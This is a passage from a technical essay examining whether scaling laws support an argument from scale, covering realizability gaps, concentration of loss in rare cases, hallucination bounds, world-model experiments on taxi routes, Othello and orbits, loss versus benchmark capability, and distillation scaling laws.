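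Exponential lower bounds can hold even without an approximation gap. Du and colleagues also prove one for cases where a linear rule gives the best action exactly, and *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) cites similar bounds for cases where long-term values are exactly linear.

Many reinforcement-learning methods also need more than realizability. They estimate long-term value by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Their usual guarantees require this step to turn every member of the class into another member, a property called Bellman completeness. Zanette's *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* points out that enlarging the class can worsen violations of this property, because the step must then work for the new members too. The paper proves guarantees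 that need only realizability, but they require more data when the violation is larger.

An almost perfect approximation can also leave a learner's behaviour unconstrained. Suppose a policy is provably close to optimal for each of the 99 coins, but behaves absurdly whenever the share of heads after a billion flips is between 0.702 and 0.704. The guarantee still holds, because such a share is practically impossible with any of the 99 coins, but it is practically certain with the 0.703 coin, so the policy will almost certainly behave absurdly there.

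Training might be unlikely to produce such a policy, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. A policy that is optimal under the learner's prior is somewhat safer. It never chooses an action that is worse than another in all circumstances, provided that actions don't affect observations and some hypothesis with positive prior probability allows every possible history. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism aims for broader guarantees for environments outside the hypothesis class.

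### Gradual and abrupt failures

In the next table, ε is the KL divergence per observation in the Bayesian rows and the distance for whole texts in the row on generated text. In the other rows it is the largest error in a predicted reward or value. The table leaves out constants and estimation error.

| Guarantee | Truth in the class | Nearest member ε away | Effect of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
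| Average excess loss of a Bayesian learner | 0 | At most ε | Gradual |
| Average squared error on the training distribution | 0 | ε² | Gradual |
| Reward lost by an action found in few tries | 0 | ε√d | Gradual, but multiplied |
| Long-term value lost in control | 0 | ε√d/(1 − γ)² | Gradual, but multiplied |
| Squared distance of generated texts from real ones | 0 | Up to Hε² | Breaks for long texts |
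| Total excess loss of a Bayesian learner | At most ln(1/w) | No limit | Breaks |
| Tries needed to find an action within about ε of the best | About d | Exponential in d | Breaks |

Except for the Bayesian total, the last four rows of the table describe worst cases, and several conditions rule them out. Amplification in generated text doesn't occur if the best model is also close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a real text far too little probability. Model A fails this condition because of the all-heads documents.

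In control, it helps if the training data cover the situations that the learner's actions will lead to. If no situation is more than C times as common after deployment as in training, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. Du and colleagues list polynomial guarantees that depend on such conditions, but they call one of the most common versions "quite limiting".

An imitator can also avoid some errors by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proves a guarantee for such learners that weakens gradually when the expert is outside the class. It measures the gap between the expert and the class by the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert's at any point in a run. This probability can be large even when the error per step is small. A policy that departs independently on 0.1% of steps has a 63% chance of departing at least once in a 1,000-step run.

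Finally, large errors are harmless if they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives the example of a learner that assumes the first of two actions always has three times the reward of the second. If the true rewards are 20 and 18, the best fit is wrong by 8.5, but the learner still always prefers the first action, which is better. If the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, the best fit is wrong by only 0.125, but the learner prefers the worse action however much data it collects.

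## Average loss and rare situations

A model's training loss is an average over all its training text, so rare situations barely affect it. Premise 4 is that a small average error means a small error wherever someone relies on a prediction. That holds almost everywhere if the remaining loss is spread thinly over all text. It can fail in rare situations if the loss is concentrated in a long tail of rare patterns, because the model can then be nearly perfect on common text and useless on the rest.

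### Average and worst-case error

Let KL(x) be the KL divergence from the truth to a model's prediction in situation x. A class of models is approximately realizable on average if some model in it has an average KL(x) below a small ε, with each situation weighted by its frequency. It is approximately realizable in the worst case if some model in it has KL(x) below ε in every situation that can occur.

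A bound on the average does limit the error in each situation. A situation with frequency π adds π × KL(x) to the average, so

KL(x) ≤ ε/π.

Suppose ε is 0.03 nats per token, which is what OpenAI's newest model would have if the irreducible loss on the company's code were 0.70. For a situation that comes up once in a million tokens, the bound limits the excess loss to 30,000 nats. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has an excess loss of at most 10.8 nats, so in any situation rarer than about one token in 360, the bound doesn't rule out a model that does no better than guessing uniformly.

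If only one token is correct in the one-in-a-million situation, and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001, its loss on that token is 9.2 nats, which adds 0.000009 nats to the average loss. A thousand different mistakes of this kind would add 0.009 nats. But a service that processed a trillion tokens of similar text would encounter each of these situations about a million times.

### Power laws from a long tail

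Several theories of scaling laws imply that the remaining loss does lie in rare cases. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that only memorizes. Each example has one feature, such as a word, which determines its label. The learner stores every pair it sees and errs only when a feature is new. If feature i has probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ.

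With m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). But word frequencies and many others in nature follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The error then falls as the power law n^(−α/(1+α)). At any point, most of the error comes from features with a frequency of around 1/n. More data removes the errors on those features and leaves errors on rarer ones. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), theorists of human activity had independently derived the same exponent for debugging, assembly and repair work.

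Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so the theory explains only the data term. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to model size. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete facts and skills, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If use follows Zipf's law, a network that has learned n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). This loss falls as N^(−α) if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, and as D^(−α/(1+α)) if every quantum takes the same number of examples to learn.

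These formulas link the two exponents in the Chinchilla law. The published model exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. The agreement is worse in the 2024 refit, where the model exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26 but the fitted value is 0.37.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 small parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each problem fairly suddenly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Their evidence from language models is looser. They grouped tokens that a small Pythia model seemed to predict in the same way, and the group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything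 a model learns is discrete.

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) leave out the details of the network. They rank patterns by frequency and assume that a model has learned everything up to some rank, the frontier, and nothing beyond it. Parameters, data and training steps each limit how far the frontier can get, and the tightest limit determines the loss. The Chinchilla law adds its terms instead. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues is in between, since it comes close to taking the larger term when k is small. Zou and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data with 1,000 distinct tokens.

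### Halving the loss

To see what these theories imply for rare cases, suppose the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.34), which corresponds to a model exponent of 0.34. Suppose also that the learner makes no errors on the patterns it has learned and fails on all the others.

| Patterns learned | Share of cases it fails on | Frequency of the most common unlearned pattern |
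|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 million | 0.76% | 1 in 390 million |
| 7.7 million | 0.38% | 1 in 6 billion |
| 59 million | 0.19% | 1 in 92 billion |

Each halving of the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many patterns. The new patterns are also about 15 times rarer, so the learner needs about 15 times as much data to see them.

These factors are very sensitive to the exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which would mean 4,200 times as many patterns for each halving. But that exponent describes the total loss, with no irreducible part subtracted. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed an irreducible part and got 0.191 for the same family on different text, which gives a factor of 38.

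The average error in the table keeps halving, but the error on any pattern the learner hasn't reached stays the same, so the worst-case error never improves. Testing doesn't help much either. In the last row, trying a billion random cases would reveal about 1.9 million failures, nearly all on different patterns, so fixing those failures would hardly change the failure rate.

The main weakness of the example is that real networks don't treat every pattern separately. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with one whose data come from a hierarchy of rules. That learner's performance depends on how many rules it has inferred. An extremely rare sentence can still follow common rules, and a learner that knows those rules can handle it.

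### Theories that put the loss elsewhere

Power laws can also arise without a long tail. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth d-dimensional surface, divides the surface into regions, and uses a linear approximation in each. The approximation error then falls as N^(−2/d), the usual rate for a function with two derivatives. The KL divergence is proportional to the square of that error, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−4/d), in proportion to the fourth power of the regions' width.

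Halving the loss then means making every region about 16% narrower, and predictions improve everywhere at once. This would support premise 4. But *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which develops the theory further, assumes that training and test points are spread evenly over the surface. That assumption leaves no rare regions, so we can't use the theory to predict how a network would do in one.

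The evidence for the geometric account is mixed. The account works well for networks that learn to imitate randomly generated networks, but Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear on standard image datasets. For GPT-type language models, the measured exponent implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. The theory permits this difference, because the loss can fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the target has a simple structure, but the result does little to confirm the theory.

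If extra training text helps mainly by letting a model use a longer context, as Cagnetta and colleagues argue, the remaining loss comes mostly from failing to use distant context. In their experiments, as training data grew, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than the total loss fell. Such a model would make errors on common and rare subjects alike, wherever the next word depends on something many sentences earlier. Cagnetta and colleagues also point out that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained power-law scaling from data without power-law frequencies. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for a long tail in the data.

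All three mechanisms could operate in the same model. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of about 10 million individual tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average, which gives some support for a concentrated loss. Many of those high-loss tokens may just be unpredictable, though, so this doesn't show that the reducible part of the loss is equally concentrated.

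### Rare facts in recent models

Factual recall is a more direct test, because factual questions have known answers. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. They used the number of publications on a topic as a proxy for its frequency in training data. Among 16 models with known sizes, model size and publication count together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Larger models also recalled less-cited work. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

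DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. However, V4 Pro's scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of publications, so one low score based on ten references is weak evidence about its performance on other rare topics. The fitted coefficients are also less discouraging than the Zipf example, since they imply that a topic with a tenth as many publications needs only about twice as many parameters for the same quality.

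When a model lacks a rare fact, it tends to give something common instead. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for all 24 topics.

Some of these errors aren't due to missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's preceding text. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro when it answered without reasoning first.

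| Facts from | Encoded | Known, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|
| The most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| The least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

The test for knowing a fact is stricter, which explains part of the drop between the columns, but it is equally strict for popular and rare facts. The popularity gap is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall. This matters for premise 4 because the encoding test resembles pretraining. A model can have a low loss on a rare fact in the kind of text it was trained on and still fail when someone asks about it directly.

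Increasing model size also improved encoding more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts it had encoded but couldn't recall.

### Facts that appear once

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that the best learner must often memorize examples that appear only once in the training data. Suppose a collection of n photographs includes a single picture of an unusual breed of dog. The learner can't tell whether the picture is an outlier that will never recur or shows one of many breeds that each have a frequency of around 1/n. If frequencies have a long tail, these rare breeds together make up a substantial share of new photographs. A learner that ignored every example it saw only once would get these photographs wrong, so it does better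 to memorize such examples, even though some are errors. A large language model can't memorize all its training text, because its weights store only a few bits per parameter.

Other facts don't appear in the training data at all, and the facts that appear only once help to estimate how many are missing. Alan Turing showed that the probability that the next observation is new is roughly the fraction of past observations that appeared exactly once. That probability is also the error of Hutter's learner.

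*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses Turing's estimate to derive a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the bound is about a fifth for a model that always answers. Kalai and Vempala proved a related result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Suppose 10% of the birthday notices in the world's text state facts that the training data lack. A calibrated model must also produce unseen statements about 10% of the time. It cannot tell which are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. *Innovation* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that the hallucination rate is about equal to the probability of unseen facts, provided that possible unseen statements greatly outnumber the training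 examples.

This is estimation error, so more parameters can't remove it. Lower average loss doesn't remove it either, since the theorem concerns models that are already calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general, because there is a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at close to this rate. A model can avoid the false statements by saying that it doesn't know, which is safer but still fails to give a correct prediction.

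### Which groups catch up

Rare cases matter most when they belong to particular people or subjects. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three corpora and tracked the ratio between losses on different kinds of test text. If each loss follows a power law in training computation F, so does the ratio:

loss on group / loss on baseline = γF^Δ,

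where γ sets the initial gap. The group catches up if Δ is negative and falls further behind if it is positive.

The gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. On one corpus, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as computation grew a hundredfold, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The models also improved on every variety of written English tested, but those gaps did not consistently close. Relative to American English, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computation, Singaporean English stayed about level, Nigerian English lost 0.3 to 0.8 points, and Sri Lankan English lost 0.5 to 0.9. Varieties with more English speakers online did better, with a correlation of at least 0.82 on every corpus.

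Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Increasing model size changed the gaps in much the same way as increasing computation, but training a model of fixed size on more text barely changed them. So the model term, which should vanish according to premise 3, seems to shrink at different rates for different groups.

The ratios compare total losses, so they can make one group appear to fall behind when it hasn't. Suppose two kinds of text have irreducible losses of 0.50 and 0.55 bits per byte, and a model's reducible loss is the same on both. As the reducible loss falls from 0.5 to zero, the ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.10, even though the model is equally close to the truth on both. Differences in irreducible loss could therefore explain some of the widening gaps, although they wouldn't obviously explain the correlation with the number of speakers. The models were also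 small, and Chinchilla's training took about 6,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs.

### Retrieval and reasoning

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that people don't use the network on its own. A deployed system can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding what it finds to the model's input. *RPDR* (2026) uses retrieval for questions about rarely mentioned subjects, on the grounds that even large models struggle to memorize these subjects and often confuse them with better-known ones. Smith and colleagues also recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall. With retrieval, a fact needs to appear only once in the documents the system searches, so its frequency in the training data matters much less.

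Reasoning before answering also helps models recall facts. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it let models designed for reasoning recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5. The strongest models still failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

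The reply works well for written facts, but less well when a rare situation calls for judgement, since no document may contain the answer. It also helps only if the system searches or reasons when it needs to. Calderon and colleagues note that a model must detect when direct recall isn't enough, and a model that confuses a rare case with a common one may not check. A developer could make the system search and reason every time, though it would cost more to run. Its reliability on rare cases would then depend on the quality of the search and reasoning, which the pretraining loss curves behind the argument from scale don't measure.

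## Predicting the training text and modelling the world behind it

Premise 5 of the argument from scale is that the distribution a network fits in training is the environment it will face. A language model fits a distribution over texts, but its users mostly care about the world that the texts describe. Even a perfect predictor of the text can be wrong about that world, because different worlds can produce the same text. (Other agents in the environment cause a further problem for premise 5.)

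### One log, two worlds

Suppose a log records each morning whether a lamp is on and whether a gate is open. The lamp is on half the time. On 90% of mornings the gate matches it, open when the lamp is on and shut when it is off. In world A, the lamp's switch also controls the gate but sets it wrongly one time in ten. In world B, a guard opens the gate on a random half of mornings, then sets the lamp to match, making a mistake one time in ten. Both worlds produce the same distribution of logs. A learner that knows this distribution exactly has a loss of 1.018 nats per morning, all of it irreducible.

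When the learner itself switches on the lamp, the gate opens 90% of the time in world A but only 50% of the time in world B, because there the guard has already decided. A learner in world B that still predicts 90% has an excess loss of 0.511 nats on each of these mornings, and if its goal is to have the gate open, it will keep switching on a lamp that has no effect. A bigger network or a longer log wouldn't help, since both worlds fit the log equally well.

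A learner realizes the training distribution if it can represent the true probability of every next token in the training text. To realize the process behind the text, it must also represent what would happen after actions that the text doesn't record. Scaling laws measure only how far the learner is from the training distribution.

Unlike this log, human writing also records what happened when someone intervened, because people write about experiments, repairs and accidents. If a few log entries recorded that a visitor had switched the lamp on by hand and the gate had stayed shut, the two worlds would no longer produce the same text, and a perfect predictor would have to distinguish them.

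Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out when low loss requires this. The theory treats a model as an encoding that sorts possible states of the world into groups. The model then predicts the next token Y from the group and the preceding text C. If W is the state of the world, the lowest loss such a model can reach is

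H(Y|C, W) + average divergence within groups.

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows both the text so far and the state of the world. The second is the average KL divergence from each state's true next-token probabilities to the average for its group. It is zero exactly when the model groups together only states that have the same next-token probabilities in the training text.

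In the lamp example, suppose the two worlds are equally likely. On a morning when someone switches the lamp on by hand, the best prediction for a model that doesn't distinguish the worlds is 70%, and its average loss is 0.102 nats higher than that of a model that does. If one entry in 10,000 describes such a morning, telling the worlds apart lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 nats per entry. Dalla Riva predicts that a model under pressure to be simple will first lose distinctions that, like this one, reduce the loss only slightly. Even a model with the lowest possible training loss can fail in use if its users need distinctions that are absent from the training text.

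These results concern the best possible loss, and gradient descent may not reach it. Dalla Riva tested them on very small transformers and a few translated books, where the language of each book stood for a world state. The tests support the mathematics but are too small to show what large models keep.

### Street maps and game boards

Researchers can more easily check whether a network has recovered the world behind its data when they know that world exactly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. They wrote taxi routes as a start, a destination and a list of turns, and trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next turn. They built separate training sets from shortest routes, from shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths,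 and from random walks.

All the models did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a simple classifier could identify the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity at least 91% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then added a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after both. The table gives the scores on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that stayed legal when random detours replaced some of the model's turns.

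| Training routes | Same-place score | Legal routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

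Unlike the lamp log, the rules for routes determine the map. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that correctly predicts the legal next moves after every possible sequence has recovered the whole structure. But a model can be nearly right without recovering any of it. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet its moves are legal on more than 99% of boards.

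The detour results show that the training data's coverage matters too. Shortest routes never include a taxi that has just taken a wrong turn, so a model can predict them perfectly and still be unable to recover from one. Random walks often include such situations. This difference matters more for premise 5 than the strange maps do, because the loss on shortest routes couldn't have revealed it.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the random-walk model has no coherent map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the model's internal record of the taxi's position to a place next to the destination, the next move usually took the taxi to the destination, so the model was using that record to choose turns. They also inserted the model's internal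 code for one intersection and gave the model a legal move. For 77% of streets, the code that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

The map drawings had used journeys with a median of 32 moves between start and destination, whereas training rides began 9 moves from their goal. Late in a long journey, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and codes for other intersections interfere with it. The model then makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors. The same-place test was also misleading. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and the model placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, even though 94 pairs failed the test.

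This is a good reply to the claim that predicting turns can't produce a map. It gives less support to premise 5, because the model still made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long journeys and on 26% of those with frequent adversarial detours. A network can represent the world accurately and still lose track of its position when conditions differ from training.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave similarly mixed results. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers only on lists of moves and could read the state of the board from the networks' internal activity. Vafa and colleagues later tested two of these networks. The one trained on randomly generated games passed their tests and played almost perfectly after the researchers forced changes to its moves. The one trained on championship games failed, although the two had scored about equally on the usual tests. Good players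 avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so championship games cover fewer of the board's possible states.

### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

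They then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had organized its knowledge around Newton's laws, it should have learned to predict the forces easily, but its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that matched these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

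The comparison isn't quite fair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which can barely be inferred from the positions. A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path. A heavy planet does make its sun wobble, but even Jupiter moves the sun by only about a third of the smallest distance the data could record. So part of the answer was missing from the training data, as in the lamp log. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. The orbits do show how gravity weakens with distance, yet three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all.

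Vafa and colleagues found a possible clue to what such networks learn instead. When they trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had the wrong pieces but the right legal next moves. Confusing two boards with the same legal moves doesn't affect predictions of the next move, but a perfect predictor must eventually tell them apart because their legal moves usually differ later. Beckmann and colleagues saw a related pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. This similarity helps the taxi model because a small error about the taxi's position usually still leads to a legal turn.

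In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original network's failure to learn the law of gravity to its design. That network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring values. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs in training, so that the network learned to correct its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With only the last two, its internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the network encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly.

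A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's account if its design favours it. The network with the longer window predicted better, however, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. Choosing the network with the lower error would therefore have selected the less accurate account of the force. For a single planet around a sun, the two accounts predict the same path, just as the two worlds produce the same log. Their predictions would differ if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the network with forces would cope with something that new.

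### What competent agents must know

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees the current one. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent is given a goal of up to n steps and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

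The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time, and someone offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then open the door more than k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then open it at most k times. An ideal agent presses red when k is 69 or less and blue when k is 70 or more. An observer who varies k and watches the buttons can therefore read off the 70%. For a small failure rate and long goals, the error in the extracted probabilities is, up to constants,

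δ/√n + 1/n.

The proof uses only the agent's behaviour, so the agent needn't store these probabilities in any recognizable form. In experiments, the extracted model became more accurate as agents learned to achieve longer goals, even when the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption.

An agent that could reliably open the gate in the lamp example would therefore have to behave differently in worlds A and B. This supports the idea that capable systems model the world and not just the text. But the theorem assumes competence in the environment, which a low loss on text doesn't establish. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its first action can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, so the argument depends on goals with several steps.

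The assumptions also leave out much of what makes the real world hard. No agent sees the full state of the world, and an agent inside the world is part of what changes. Even when the assumptions hold, an agent with a nonzero failure rate and goals of limited length can be badly wrong about rare transitions, because the bound on its error is much looser relative to a probability of one in a million than to a probability of one half. The theorem also implies that an agent too small to represent how its environment works will not be competent at some of these goals.

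### Equal loss, unequal capability

In commercial models, too, loss has not reliably tracked capability. In his response to OpenAI's loss curve, Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's underlying model, in which a benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve as a system's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. In the figures that Faisal (2026) gives in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140.

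Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its public index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress.

All of OpenAI's losses come from the same test data, so models with equal losses also have equal reducible losses, even though nobody knows the irreducible part. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 therefore started from networks about equally far from the distribution of that text. Most of the difference between the models came later, from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect because researchers measure it before that stage.

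Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to use knowledge they already had, for example by reasoning in writing before they answer. It may also have taught them something that text doesn't contain, since a model that tries a step that fails gets the kind of evidence that the learner in the lamp example lacked. The benchmark scores don't separate these explanations, and they are only a rough measure of how well a system models the world. But they do show that pretraining loss alone isn't enough to judge how a finished system will perform in the world.

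Loss still provides a lot of information about a model's capabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's loss and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress didn't require better prediction of text. The result was much the same when Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other material.

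A model can also be capable despite a high loss. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Kaplan therefore treats a low loss as evidence that a model has at least a certain level of capability, and doesn't infer an upper limit from it.

Training on the results of a model's own actions could close some of the gap between text and world, but developers have to build the environments in which the model acts, and these can differ from the real world just as a corpus can. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of such environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

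## Small models that imitate or predict larger ones

Estimates of how far a language model is from the true distribution of text depend on a guess about the entropy of text. When the target is another network, researchers can run it to get its probability for every possible next token, then calculate the KL divergence from the target to an imitator exactly on any text. They can also choose whether the problem is realizable by giving the imitator either the target's architecture, which can represent the target perfectly, or a much smaller one, which almost certainly can't.

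### Distillation and its loss

In distillation, a network called the student learns from the probabilities of another network, the teacher. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that came next, whereas a teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next. If p is the teacher's distribution at some point in a text and q is the student's, the distillation loss is the sum over all tokens of −p ln q, which equals

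entropy of p + KL(p‖q).

This loss has the same form as the loss on text, except that the first term, the teacher's entropy, is known. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 70% and the student gives it 60%, the loss is 0.632 nats. The teacher's entropy is 0.611 nats, so the student is about 0.02 nats from its target. Many developers also add some of the ordinary loss on real text.

### A stronger teacher, a worse student

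Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text that the teachers hadn't seen. In some runs the researchers kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they did the reverse. They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss on text, L_T. To 697 runs they fitted

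L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.55) × [1 + (L_T/1.315L₀)^11.1]^(−47) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764.

Here L_S is the student's loss on real text, N is its parameter count, D is the number of tokens it learned from, and L₀ is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on that many tokens. The factor in square brackets is close to zero for a weak teacher, which the student can match almost completely, and close to one for a strong teacher. The table applies the formula to a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, whose L₀ is 2.48.

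| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.40 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.20 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.00 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.80 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 2.2, and a better one makes the student slightly worse, an effect called the capacity gap. From the second row on, neighbouring rows differ by only about as much as the fit's errors (roughly 1%), and the last row is an extrapolation, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw better teachers produce worse students in their runs. In every case, the KL divergence from teacher to student grew as the teacher improved. The students were still well calibrated on real text, so checking their calibration against the text wouldn't have revealed how far they were from their teachers.

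They prove that the same thing happens in a simplified model. Suppose the right answer is a sum of four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the squares of a network's weights can add up to at most 1. A teacher that can represent only the first pattern gives it a weight of 1, for a squared error of 3. A teacher that can represent all four gives each a weight of 0.5, for a squared error of 1. A student that can represent only the first pattern copies a weight of 1 from the first teacher but 0.5 from the second, so its squared error is 3 with the first teacher and 3.25 with the second. The student does worse with the better teacher because that teacher puts less weight on the first pattern to make room for the other three, which the student can't represent.

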